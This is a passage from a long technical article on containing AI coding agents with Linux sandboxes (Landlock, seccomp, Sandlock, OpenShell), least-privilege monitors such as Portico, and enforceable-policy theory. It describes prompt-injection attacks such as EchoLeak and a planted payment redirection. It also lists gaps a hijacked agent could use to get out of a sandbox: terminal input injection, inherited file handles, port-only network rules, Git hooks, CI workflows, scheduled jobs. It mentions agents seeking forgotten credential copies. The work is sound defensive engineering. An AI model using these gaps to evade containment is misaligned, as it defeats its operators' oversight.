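| 8 | One call that restricts every thread of a program | Each thread has to restrict itself |
| 9 | Limits on local sockets that have a file path | No limit |
| 10 | Rules for UDP ports | No limit |
| 11 | An option that sets no_new_privs only if the rules take effect | The launcher sets it in a separate call |
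| 12 | Rules for capabilities and namespaces | No limit |

Many developers run ssh-agent, a program that keeps unlocked keys in memory and uses them for any process that connects to its local socket. Version 9 can block that connection. On an older kernel, the coding agent might still log in to the production server through ssh-agent even if it can't read the production key file. Version 12 lets a launcher restrict the capabilities an agent would gain by creating a user namespace. Salaün recommends restricting capabilities and namespaces together, because limiting only one leaves a way to reach more of the kernel.

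Machines often run kernels that support fewer rules than the latest documentation describes. The copy of the documentation that Debian distributes with Linux 6.19 lists rules for TCP ports, but none for UDP ports or local sockets with paths. An agent on such a machine can send UDP traffic even if its launcher was written to forbid it, unless another control blocks the traffic.

### What Landlock leaves open

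Landlock's network rules filter connections by port, not by host. The agent needs port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, to download packages from the registry in steps 6 and 23. A rule that allows those downloads also allows the agent to connect to an attacker's server on the same port. Limiting the agent to particular hosts requires another mechanism, such as a proxy or a supervisor.

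Some file operations are also outside its control. Salaün lists several, including reading a file's details and changing its permissions or owner. An agent that can't open the key can still find out that the key exists and how big it is. Because the agent runs as the developer, it may also be able to make the key readable to other users of the machine. A seccomp filter could refuse all permission changes, but build tools often need to change permissions in the project.

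A process keeps access to files it opened before the restriction took effect. The kernel checks permission to read or write when a process opens a file, and then gives the process a handle. If the launcher had the key open when it forked, the agent would inherit the handle and could read the key through it, so launchers should close every handle the agent doesn't need before calling exec. A process outside the sandbox can also pass an open handle to one inside.

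Programs normally inherit handles to the terminal for input and output, which are easy to overlook. Older Linux systems let a process insert characters into its terminal as if someone had typed them. An agent could use this to leave a command for the developer's shell, which runs outside the sandbox. Modern systems usually reserve the feature for privileged processes. For older ones, Salaün recommends closing the inherited terminal handles or reopening them with restrictions.

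Most containers use OverlayFS to combine a read-only image and a writable layer into a single view. Landlock treats the layers and the combined view as separate directories, so a rule on the folder where the host stores a layer doesn't restrict the same files inside the container. If the operator instead mounts a directory, such as the project, directly from the host, a rule on that directory applies at both its host and container paths.

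### Combining several sets of rules

An agent may run under several rule sets at once. A company's launcher might apply one to the harness, and the harness might apply another to each command. Let R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ be the sets of accesses that each one permits, including every kind of action it doesn't cover. The process can make only the accesses in their intersection:

E = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Adding another rule set gives E ∩ Rₙ₊₁, which is never larger than E, so a later set can remove access but can't add any. Suppose the launcher applies the rules described above (R₁), and the harness applies a second set (R₂) to the test command. R₂ makes the source code read-only but mistakenly allows reading anywhere in the home directory.

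| Access | R₁ | R₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change the source code | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Write to the temporary directory | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the production key | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

The mistake in R₂ does no harm, because R₁ still blocks access to the key. For the same reason, an attacker gains nothing by persuading the agent to apply a more permissive rule set. Ordinary file permissions and any other security module must also allow the access. Similarly, the kernel runs all seccomp filters and applies the strictest result.

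Within a single rule set, by contrast, one matching rule is enough to grant access. If R₁ and R₂ had each contained a careless rule allowing access to the whole home directory, the key would have been exposed.

Linux allows at most 16 layers of Landlock rules. An agent that starts other agents, each with its own sandbox, could in principle reach this limit. The next attempt to add a layer fails with an error, and a launcher that ignores the error starts its program with only the inherited rules.

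### Sandlock

Rules fixed at launch can't use a value that exists only when the program makes a system call, such as the address it is about to contact. *Sandlock*, published in May 2026, presents a Linux sandbox for coding agents that handles such cases with a small supervisor. The sandbox needs no root access, container image or separate kernel.

Sandlock enforces each rule at the earliest point where a sound decision is possible. Landlock handles rules that the developer can settle before exec, such as which directories are readable, and a seccomp filter refuses calls that Landlock doesn't cover. The filter passes a call to the supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox, when the decision depends on a host address, a web request, a command's arguments or a count of running processes. If none of these layers can decide without a race, Sandlock refuses the call. The child process waits before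 exec until the supervisor is ready, so the agent's program can't make calls before the supervisor can check them.

The supervisor avoids the time-of-check race for some calls by carrying them out itself. When a program calls `connect`, the supervisor obtains a copy of the program's socket handle, reads the destination address once and checks it. It then connects to the checked address itself, so the kernel never rereads the address from the program's memory. The supervisor can't do this for exec, which has to happen in the calling process. Instead, before reading exec's arguments, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could alter them. If the system doesn't permit this, Sandlock refuses to start the program.

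Sandlock looks up each host named in the network policy once, at launch, and keeps the resulting addresses, so an attacker can't change them later through DNS. Because of this, the policy can't use a wildcard to cover all of a company's subdomains. Sandlock can also restrict the method and path of web requests by sending them through a local proxy, but for encrypted traffic the program has to trust a certificate that Sandlock installs. Without the certificate, the agent can make any encrypted request to a permitted server.

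A developer can also write a function that Sandlock calls when certain events occur. In the paper's example, a package installation needs the network but the tests that follow don't, so the function can withdraw network access for the rest of that run when the test program starts. The function can't reliably recognise a dangerous program by name, because an attacker can rename it, so the paper treats command arguments as a signal for tightening other rules. If a single Sandlock sandbox held the whole agent in the running example, cutting off the network at the first test would make the download in step 23 fail. A harness that starts a new sandbox for each command avoids this, because step 23 begins with fresh rules.

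Two further features deal with mistakes and prompt injection. Sandlock can hold a command's file changes in a separate area until the developer accepts or discards them, which would protect the test data in the example from a mistaken deletion. It doesn't hold back network requests, so this feature can't undo an upload. Sandlock can also divide a task into stages connected by pipes. One stage might read private data without network access, while another has network access but sees only what arrives through the pipe. An attacker who controls the first stage can still influence what it sends, and the developer has to choose a sensible division.

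The paper reports tests on a laptop-class processor running Linux 6.18. Starting a trivial command took about 5 milliseconds longer under Sandlock than without it, and Docker was about 44 times slower from start to finish. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the noise. That test used the default fixed rules, so it gives little information about the supervisor's overhead. In a separate test that sent small messages through the supervisor, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, compared with 19 under Docker. The slowest 1% took at least 114 microseconds, up from 33. This delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model, but it might matter for a test suite that exchanges many messages with a database.

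The security evidence is thinner. Sandlock behaved correctly in ten scripted checks, such as attempts to read a forbidden file, contact an unlisted host and start too many processes. These checks show that the rules work in ordinary use, but not whether they would stop a skilled attacker. Python, Node.js and two common build and test tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories, and the paper leaves a broader compatibility study for later.

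Sandlock relies on the host kernel and its own supervisor being correct, so a kernel bug can defeat it. For hostile users who share a machine, the paper recommends a microVM instead. Sandlock's memory limit counts the address space that programs request through certain calls. This is adequate for buggy code but weaker than the kernel's own control groups against a deliberate attack. Sandlock as a whole is around 7,000 lines of code, small enough for people to review, which was Anderson's third condition for a reference monitor. The Linux kernel beneath it is far larger.

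Some well-known coding agents use the same kernel features. In 2025, OpenAI used Landlock and seccomp for Codex's sandbox on Linux. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, released the same year, used namespaces and seccomp, with bubblewrap as the launcher. Both companies change these products often, so an operator should check the current version.

### When rules fail to load

A launcher can start an agent without these rules in force and give no obvious sign. The kernel may be too old for Landlock, or an administrator may have left Landlock out of the list of security modules enabled at boot. The same Kubernetes manifest could therefore produce different protection on two nodes. Under gVisor, the protection depends on which of these features the Sentry implements.

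The kernel's documentation encourages launchers to continue when Landlock, or some of its rights, are missing. If Landlock is missing, the sample code prints a message and returns normally. If only some rights are missing, it removes them from the rule set and applies the rest. Salaün explains that this gives users as much protection as their kernel can provide. The approach suits an ordinary program, such as a photo viewer, that needs some defence against its own bugs. It is a poor default for an agent, because the developer may have turned off approval prompts on the assumption that the sandbox works. Sandlock instead refuses to start unless the kernel has Landlock version 6 or later, which requires Linux 6.12 or later.

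A mistake in a policy file can have the same effect. On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for the file that companies use to control its Copilot coding tools. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A validator catches a missing bracket or an unknown setting before a company distributes the file, but it can't check whether a laptop received the file or whether that laptop's operating system can enforce it.

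Several of Copilot's settings deal with these later failures. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* lists a sandbox option, `failIfUnavailable`, and Convective reports that the sandbox in the Copilot app, released on 23 September, stops with an error when it can't be applied. If the setting that disables Copilot's "allow everything" mode contains a value the command-line tool doesn't recognise, the tool logs the problem and disables the mode anyway. When several sources list operations that can proceed without a prompt, Copilot skips the prompt only for those that all the sources allow, much as Landlock permits only what all its layers allow. Administrators can also require a fresh download of the policy at startup, so that a session doesn't begin under an old copy.

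GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that when a company distributes the policy as a file, machines that never receive the file remain unrestricted. Developers can partly check delivery from their own machines with a diagnostic command, described in Visual Studio Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, that shows a setting's current value and its source. The command confirms what the editor has loaded, but it doesn't confirm that the kernel will block a forbidden action.

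### Trying a forbidden action first

The most direct way to check the rules is to attempt something they forbid before giving the agent any work. Roy and Narang recommend this for Docker's sandboxes. In an earlier exercise they describe, Roy first blocked all outgoing traffic, then allowed the addresses the task needed and looked at what else the software tried to contact. For them, the useful part was seeing a real request fail at the network boundary. Their article extends the method to a team's shared file and network rules.

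In a training lab, Collabnix's *AI Governance at Enterprise Scale*, users of Docker Sandboxes look for a login key and a file of cloud credentials, and find neither inside the sandbox. They ask the agent to print its API key, which it can't do because Docker's proxy holds the key. They also block the main Python package registry and watch an installation fail. According to the University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI*, the policy log shows which requests the product blocked and why, so a user can tell a refusal from a network fault.

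The developer in the running example could do something similar with a short script:

```sh
cat src/main.py > /dev/null            # should succeed
cat ~/.ssh/decoy_key                   # should fail
touch ~/outside-project                # should fail
curl -m 5 https://registry.example/    # should succeed
curl -m 5 https://blocked.example/     # should fail
```

The agent has to run the script through its own shell tool, because running it in an ordinary terminal tests the developer's access instead. The file in the second line should be a decoy that the developer places beside the real key. If the sandbox were off, a test on the real key would put it in the model's prompt and send it to the model's provider.

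The lines that should succeed are as important as the others, because if the network is down, both web requests fail and the result looks like a working block. A "permission denied" error points to a rule, while "no such file" may mean only that someone mistyped the path. If Landlock were the only network control, the last line would connect, because the rules allow port 443 for every server. The developer would then know, before step 1, that the sandbox needs a proxy or a supervisor.

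Nobody can loosen Landlock or seccomp rules on a running process, so if the test shows that an action is blocked, it will stay blocked for that process and its descendants through step 40. However, a harness that builds a new sandbox for each command could make a mistake in a later one. Convective recommends keeping the attempts in a script and running it after every change, because a software update can disable a working rule without warning. It also recommends listing every place where an agent can run. Copilot's local sandbox, for example, doesn't apply to sessions in the cloud or on remote machines, so a test that passes on a laptop doesn't cover those sessions.

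## What rules fixed at launch cannot decide

A launch-time rule that passes such a test applies the same way at step 1 and at step 40. This is ideal for the production key, because no step needs it. Other permissions are harder to settle in advance. The agent may need a permission for only one step, the permission may be harmless until the agent has read something secret, or its safety may depend on what the agent sends.

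### Permissions the agent holds but isn't using

Let N(t) be the set of rights the agent needs at step t. A grant G fixed at launch has to cover every step, so it must contain all of these sets:

G ⊇ N(1) ∪ N(2) ∪ … ∪ N(40)

In the running example, the smallest such grant has three rights. If one right held for one step counts as a right-step, the agent holds 3 × 40 = 120 of them:

| Right | Steps held | Steps needed | Steps unused |
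|---|---|---|---|
| Use the source tree | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Download from the registry | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Push to GitHub | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| Total | 120 | 43 | 77 |

So 77 right-steps, or 64%, are granted but unused. An injected instruction in step 10 could use the push right 30 steps before the task needs it.

Real grants are usually larger than this minimum, because the developer doesn't know N(t) and adds a margin. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents are valuable because they work flexibly, which tempts developers to give them broad tools and credentials at the start. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe an agent that connects to GitHub with an older, broader type of access token. It gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository its user can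 access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. A token limited to reading that repository would prevent most misuse, but the user's next task might be to fix a build, which requires write access.

Some rights are more dangerous than others, but counting right-steps treats them all equally. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) weight them by harm, counting a reversible read as 1 and an irreversible action that affects other people or money as 27. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office work, generated tool calls that each task never needs, and tested whether several defences would allow them. A list that permits exactly the tools each task needs, with any arguments, still allowed 35.5% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm.

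One of the defences, Progent, has a model write a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task and revise it as results arrive. Sharma and colleagues froze the first version of the list and changed nothing else. The excess rose from 10.3% to 16.1% with one model writing the rules, and from 13.1% to 16.2% with a smaller one. The frozen lists allowed almost the same share of necessary calls, so the revisions had mostly removed permissions the tasks didn't need. This is fairly direct evidence that fixing rules at the start leaves more unneeded permissions in place. The figures probably understate the problem, because a call counts as excess only if the task never needs it, so a push right granted 39 steps before it is needed wouldn't count.

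In the same experiment, a fixed list that permitted only the exact arguments in the benchmark's own solutions allowed just 0.2% of the excess. Whoever wrote that list knew the solutions, which the developer of a coding agent doesn't. Much of the excess therefore comes from having to write the rules before anyone knows what the task involves.

### Splitting the task into shorter sandboxes

The task could instead be split into several launches. In hindsight, the developer could have run the bug fix in six sandboxes, for steps 1–5, 6, 7–22, 23, 24–39 and 40, each with only the rights its steps needed. No step would then have had a right it didn't use.

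The delay depends on the kind of sandbox. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds per command, so 40 separate sandboxes would add only a fifth of a second. Remote machines are slower. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared hosted sandboxes, containers and cloud virtual machines, and found that start-up times differed by a factor of more than 100. The difference mattered most for short jobs, like those that splitting a task produces.

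A new sandbox also loses whatever the old one held in memory, such as a running test database. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured how long it takes to carry this state over. On E2B, a service that runs agents in microVMs, saving a snapshot took about 1.07 seconds and restoring it 0.42 seconds, so the five changeovers in the example would take about 7.5 seconds. An approach that copied only the files took 14.2 seconds per restore, because it had to restart the agent and repeat its earlier actions. But restoring a memory snapshot also brings back each process's Landlock and seccomp rules unchanged, because the snapshot includes the guest kernel's record of them. Only controls outside the microVM can differ between one sandbox and the next.

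These drawbacks are tolerable for many tasks. The harder problem is deciding who chooses the rules for the next sandbox. The harness could allow access to the registry for every package installation and to GitHub for every push. This helps against a malicious package, because its code can't use the network when it runs during the tests. It helps much less against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can issue an installation or a push at any step and get the matching sandbox. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the system to do, including through its tools. By that definition, the agent still holds all three rights at every step. To reduce them, somebody other than the agent must decide during the run when each step may begin.

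Even if an agent's steps run in separate sandboxes, text it read in step 23 is still in its prompt in step 40. An operator can use two agents instead, one that reads untrusted material and another that takes the important actions without seeing it. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that the second agent gets only a restricted summary of what the first one saw, which often makes the pair less useful or forces developers to design a workflow for each task. For example, the error message that the second agent needs to fix a bug may come from an untrusted package.

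### Permission that outlasts its purpose

Some unused permissions are left over from work the agent has finished. After step 23 the agent no longer needs the registry, but a grant fixed at launch keeps access open for 17 more steps. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied this problem in coding agents and built Portico, a monitor that sits between the model and its tools.

Before the run, somebody writes a contract. It lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each temporary permission, and what it may never do. In one test task, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file, `api.py`, into another, `serialization.py`. The run goes like this:

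1. The agent starts with access to `api.py`, its test file and a command that runs the tests.
2. It requests `serialization.py`. The contract lists that file as available on request, so Portico issues a handle, a reference that works only for this task, this file and the permitted actions.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass. Portico cancels the handle and removes it from the tools the model sees.
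5. If the agent tries the old handle again, Portico refuses before the action has any effect.

The agent can't end, extend or reopen a grant by reporting its progress. Portico accepts only test results from processes it launched, events from the surrounding workflow, and human approvals. A request for an unrelated packaging note fails throughout because the contract forbids that file.

To isolate the effect of cancelling permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that started with the same rights and received the same grants at the same moments, but never cancelled them. Both completed all ten runs of the main test. When the agent later tried to reread a file it had finished with, Portico blocked it in all ten runs and the other version allowed it in all ten. Portico also blocked all six scripted attempts to write through an old handle, while the other version blocked none.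 The results were the same in six cases with a live model, which covered file changes, changes to Git's own data, and network requests.

These clean results follow from the design, since a system that never cancels permissions will always accept old ones. They show that Portico works as intended, but not how often attackers would exploit a leftover permission. Santos-Grueiro makes the same point about the live cases.

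The figures on completed work are more informative. The study included 37 coding tasks, many of which needed a file beyond the initial set, and ran each five times:

| Approach | Runs completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow initial rights, no additions | 21% | 100% |
| Portico with temporary grants | 87% (161 of 185) | 100% |
| Broad fixed list | 97% (180 of 185) | 92% |

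The first and last rows both show results for launch-time rules. The narrow rules caused most tasks to fail, while the broad rules let agents act outside the contract in about one run in twelve. Portico recovered most, but not all, of the lost work. The perfect scores for staying within the contract call for some caution, because Portico's rules and the scoring both came from the same contract.

In tests on eight real Python projects, including Flask and Requests, every approach finished all 14 tasks without a forbidden action, so the tests showed no security difference between them. In a supplementary set on real projects, Portico completed 31 of 42 cases, while the version without cancellation completed all 42. Some grants ended too early, and some models failed to ask for a new one.

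Portico also requires someone to list in advance the files an agent may request. In one check, removing `serialization.py` from that list blocked the legitimate work. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write. Portico's guarantees apply only to calls that pass through the monitor, so they don't cover a shell command that reaches a file by another route.

A process can add restrictions after launch, so a harness could drop access to the registry once the agent has finished with it. This may often happen early. In the sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, most agents needed no new packages after their first turn, and the rest kept requesting them until turn 3.7 on average. In the running example, though, dropping access after step 6 would make step 23 fail. A harness with perfect foresight could drop it after step 23, which would remove 17 of the 77 unused right-steps.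 It could never drop the right to push before step 40 and then restore it.

Cancelling a permission also doesn't erase what the agent learned by using it. Parkinson and colleagues propose leasing extra rights to an agent for limited periods, and illustrate the idea with a small simulation. In a build fix, the agent holds write access for 6 minutes, instead of the 20 it would have had from a single request at the start. In a second task, an injected instruction makes the agent collect private code. It obtains eight private repositories before its budget for extra rights runs out and it loses access to them all. About 15 minutes later it tries to publish through a public pull request, and the system refuses because it has a record that the session once held a right to private data. A check of current rights would have found no problem, since the agent no longer held any such right.

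### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it before a forbidden step. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating system controls work this way. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on the steps taken so far in the current run, not on future steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

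Write a run as a sequence of steps σ, and let p(σ) be true if the policy accepts it. Schneider shows that an enforceable policy has to meet three conditions:

- The policy judges each run separately. A program satisfies it exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ the program can produce.
- A bad beginning can't be repaired. If p is false for a finite run τ, it is false for every run that starts with τ. Otherwise the monitor would have to let τ through in the hope of a good ending, and the program might stop there.
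- Every bad run goes wrong at some definite point. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for some finite beginning of σ. Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to act.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. "The agent never opens the production key" is a safety property because a run breaks it as soon as the agent opens the file. No monitor of this kind can enforce "the agent eventually fixes the bug", which is not a safety property because any unfinished run could still succeed later.

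Information flow fails the first condition. Suppose the policy is that nobody can learn anything about a secret from the agent's network traffic. A single run can't show whether the agent complied. If the agent sends the number 7, that reveals something only if it would have sent a different number had the secret been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as no traffic after the agent reads the secret, but this also blocks harmless traffic. Schneider notes that the strictest such policy permits no runs, which makes the system perfectly secure but useless.

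The theorem sets only an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce. Monitors can't enforce some safety properties because they lack the necessary control. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a file is a safety property, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. The theorem also applies to monitors whose only response is to stop a program. A monitor that can insert or suppress actions can enforce more.

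### No sending after reading a secret

In Schneider's main example, a program may not send messages once it has read a file, a rule close to what an operator might want for an agent. The monitor that enforces it has two states, "no file read" and "file read", so it has to remember one bit. It starts in the first state, where it allows everything. A read moves it to the second, where it allows everything except sending.

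A fixed rule has no such bit, because it looks at each action by itself. If it allows reading the secret and allows sending, it also allows the two in sequence. To prevent that sequence it has to ban one of them completely:

| What the agent does | Intended policy | Fixed rule: no reading | Fixed rule: no sending | Fixed rule: both allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends, never reads the secret | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
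| Reads the secret, never sends | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sends, then reads the secret | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Reads the secret, then sends | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

None of the fixed rules matches the intended policy. The policy is a safety property, so the theorem doesn't rule out enforcing it. Basin et al. (2012) give rules about a program's past accesses as an example of what execution monitors can enforce. The fixed rules can't enforce the policy because they have no memory of earlier actions. *Tether* (2026) and *Agenra* keep records of these actions, and a later section describes such monitors.

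Launch-time rules can imitate memory in some cases. Schneider's machine only moves from the looser state to the stricter one, and the kernel likewise allows a process to tighten its rules. A program that reads the secret at a known point could give up network access first. For an agent, something has to detect the read. Sandlock's callback can withdraw network access during a run, but it doesn't receive file paths, to avoid the time-of-check race, so it can't react to a particular file. The alternative is to separate the work in advance so that the process that reads the secret never has network access, which works if the developer knows which step will need the secret.

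A fixed ban on reading the production key is enough, because the task doesn't need the key. A monitor with memory helps with secrets that the task does need. Suppose the project's tests require a database password, which the agent reads in step 12. A fixed rule would have to block either the password, so that the tests fail, or the network, so that step 6 fails. A monitor with memory allows steps 6 and 12. Any request after that could carry the password, so the monitor blocks the download in step 23 and the push in step 40, and the agent gets further than under a fixed rule but still can't finish.

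A policy that keeps a record of what an agent has seen is therefore more exact, but still inconvenient. Parkinson and colleagues' design has the same problem, because an agent that has seen both private data and untrusted text can no longer write to anything public. They suggest that the owner approve an exception, or that a trusted component produce a cleaned version of the data for a new session. A new session that reads the same material again would face the same restriction.

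Someone also has to define "send" and "read" completely. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and a monitor that misses any of them doesn't enforce the policy. For a coding agent, sending includes web requests, name lookups and the push itself.

### The same action for a good or a bad purpose

A rule about hosts and files can't account for what the agent is trying to achieve. The attack on Claude Cowork, for example, sent files to the wrong account through a permitted address.

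The problem can arise even without a shell or sandbox, as it did in a mail assistant. Chhabra and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a mid-2025 flaw in Microsoft Copilot. Emails with carefully written instructions could make Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. A mail assistant has to read its user's mail, so a rule against reading it would defeat the product's purpose.

Sharma and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and update a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has planted text in the notice telling the agent to redirect another standing payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that allows or refuses whole tools can't allow one change and block the other. The agent can't avoid the planted text either, because it needs to read the notice. *SkillScope* (2026) concludes more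 generally that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another, so the limit has to depend on what the user asked for.

More detailed rules can solve much of this problem. A rule that names the rent payment and the new amount distinguishes the two calls, but it is hard to write before anyone has read the notice. Progent's rules constrained arguments and permitted the correct amount of 1,200, but they would also have permitted a rent of zero or one cent.

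In other cases, no amount of detail in the rule would help. In step 40, a correct fix and a fix with a hidden flaw use the same command, repository and permission. The difference is in the code, and deciding whether code is harmful takes judgement. Schneider made the related point in 2000 that operating systems deal in files and connections, so policies written in those terms often only approximate what people want.

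Checks made during the run have the same limit. A monitor with memory can track what the agent did earlier but can't tell whether the new code is sound. A second model can read the code but can also be wrong. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to judge each call, allowed 30% of the weighted excess. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others because they had to measure auto mode on a smaller set of calls, and it mainly targets irreversible and destructive actions. For the push, the usual safeguard is still to have a person review the change before it takes effect.

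### Effects outside the sandbox

Rules set at launch apply to the agent's processes. Some of the agent's actions cause other programs to run with their own permissions.

The push in step 40 is one example. On many projects, pushing new code starts an automated build on GitHub's machines, which may hold credentials for publishing packages or updating servers. The rules on the agent's sandbox don't apply there. According to a study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 99.8% of 447,000 such GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. An agent that can't read the production key might still push code that runs in a workflow with access to production.

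Other effects occur later. Git can run scripts, called hooks, when someone commits or pushes, and two of Santos-Grueiro's six live cases tested changes to Git's data or hooks. A script the agent leaves in the project directory may run the next day in the developer's own terminal, outside any sandbox. An agent that operates servers may be allowed to create scheduled jobs, which keep running after its container is gone.

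Schneider's analysis explains why stopping the agent doesn't help at this point. A monitor works only if it can prevent the program from taking further steps. Deleting the sandbox stops the agent's processes, but the build, the scheduled job and the data on someone else's server are now outside the monitor's control. Undoing the agent's changes has the same limit, since Sandlock can discard a command's changes to files but can't recall a network request. The Sandlock paper suggests, but does not implement, holding outgoing web requests until the developer has accepted the file changes. That could work for the push, because the agent doesn't need an answer to continue, but not for the download in step 23, because the agent is waiting for the library.

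Fixed rules can still work if operators put them in the right place. GitHub can refuse to merge any change that a person hasn't approved, the company can give its build workflows fewer credentials, and an operator can mount Git's hooks directory as read-only. These rules are also set in advance, and the agent can't change them. But each service has to enforce its own rules, so the developer needs to know every place where the agent's work may have an effect. For irreversible actions, Parkinson and colleagues recommend an outright ban or an approval for each use. Time limits are too weak because disclosing a secret takes only seconds.

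### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules add very little overhead. *Sandlock* reports none per call when the kernel can enforce a rule by itself, as with a Landlock rule on network ports, but each message that went through the supervisor took slightly longer.

Rules fixed at launch are also predictable. A file rule produces the same result every time, so an operator can test it once and rely on it until the configuration changes. Rules and verdicts that come from a model vary more. Sharma and colleagues ran auto mode three times on the same 316 legitimate calls, and it blocked between 4 and 8 of them. Progent's verdicts on 16 legitimate calls varied depending on when in the task the calls came up. Sharma and colleagues also tested four defences with a smaller model, and all four blocked more of the calls that tasks required.

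This advantage comes more from the rules being simple than from their being fixed. AC4A, another of the defences, has a model write the permissions once, before the task starts. The permissions then stay fixed, but the model may have written the wrong ones. Agents completed 85.6% of the benchmark's tasks without AC4A and 50.5% with it.

The most important advantage of a fixed rule is that the agent can't persuade anyone to loosen it. Any control that can loosen during a run needs a way to receive the change, which an attacker may try to exploit by persuading the approving model or a tired developer. Landlock avoids this because the kernel has no procedure for removing a Landlock rule from a running process. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent can't misuse a credential the operator never gave it, however well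 it reasons, so the protection should hold as agents become more capable. This assumes the agent can't reach another copy. More capable agents are also better at finding forgotten copies, which some of the agents in Anthropic's log tried to do.

Fixed and live rules also work well together. Schneider shows that monitors of any kind combine as Landlock's layers do, so an action goes ahead only if all of them allow it. An operator can use fixed rules for what the agent should never do and live rules for permissions that come and go. If an attacker tricks the system into allowing something under a live rule, the fixed rules still apply. In the running example, the production key belongs under a fixed rule, while live rules are better suited to registry access and the right to push.

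## Rules that can change during a run: the OpenShell example

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, uses one policy file for both fixed rules and rules that can change during a run. The rules for files and users take effect when the sandbox starts and stay the same until it is deleted. The developer can replace the network rules while the agent works.

NVIDIA released OpenShell in March 2026 alongside NemoClaw. Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* describes NemoClaw as a package that combines OpenShell with NVIDIA's own language models for users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In June, NVIDIA still called OpenShell alpha software for "one developer, one environment, one gateway". Version 0.1.0 followed on 28 September, according to Blanco's *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA* (2026).

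In October, NVIDIA (2026) published a reference architecture for companies that has four components. The sandbox holds the agent and limits its files and processes. The supervisor checks outgoing requests and handles credentials. The gateway stores policies and manages many sandboxes. The policy prover checks whether a policy allows more than the organization permits.

### A policy for the bug fix

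OpenShell can use a container, a Kubernetes pod or a microVM as the isolation boundary. Suppose the developer puts the project in the sandbox's `/sandbox` directory and leaves the production key on the laptop. A policy for the start of the run could look like this:

```yaml
version: 1

# Locked when the sandbox is created
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /proc, /dev/urandom]
  read_write: [/sandbox, /tmp, /dev/null]
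landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: sandbox
  run_as_group: sandbox

# Replaceable while the agent runs
network_policies:
  packages:
    name: packages
    endpoints:
      - host: registry.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/uv
```

The `filesystem_policy` section becomes a set of Landlock rules, so the agent can't open anything outside the listed paths. The `landlock` section determines what happens if those rules can't take effect. The `process` section names an ordinary user, and OpenShell rejects a policy that names root.

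Each block under `network_policies` pairs destinations with the programs that may contact them. Here only `uv`, a Python package installer, may contact the registry. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* explains the remaining settings. With `protocol: rest`, OpenShell inspects each web request, and `read-only` allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. Changing `enforce` to `audit` would make OpenShell log violations without blocking them. If the developer left out the protocol, OpenShell would pass the connection through without reading it.

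The file has no rule for the agent's language model. The agent reaches its model through a special address, `inference.local`, and OpenShell forwards that traffic to the provider the operator has configured.

The file doesn't allow a push to GitHub either. The developer can add this block shortly before step 40:

```yaml
  push_fix:
    name: push-fix
    endpoints:
      - host: github.com
        port: 443
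        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: /acme/shop.git/info/refs
              query: {service: git-receive-pack}
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /acme/shop.git/git-receive-pack
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/git
      - path: /usr/lib/git-core/*
```

A push over the web takes two kinds of request, one to read the current state of the repository's branches and then one to upload the new commits. The second program path is included because a helper program handles Git's network traffic.

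### Why the file and user rules stay locked

OpenShell's *Policy Language*, a design document from April 2026, describes how the locked sections take effect. The supervisor forks, and the child process switches to the `sandbox` group and user. The child then tries to become root again, and the launch continues only if the attempt fails. Next, the child applies Landlock and seccomp and calls exec to start the agent.

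Because these are now kernel rules on a running process, nobody can loosen them. If the developer submits an update that adds a readable directory, the gateway returns an error naming the section that can't change. To add the directory, the developer has to create a new sandbox, which ends the current run.

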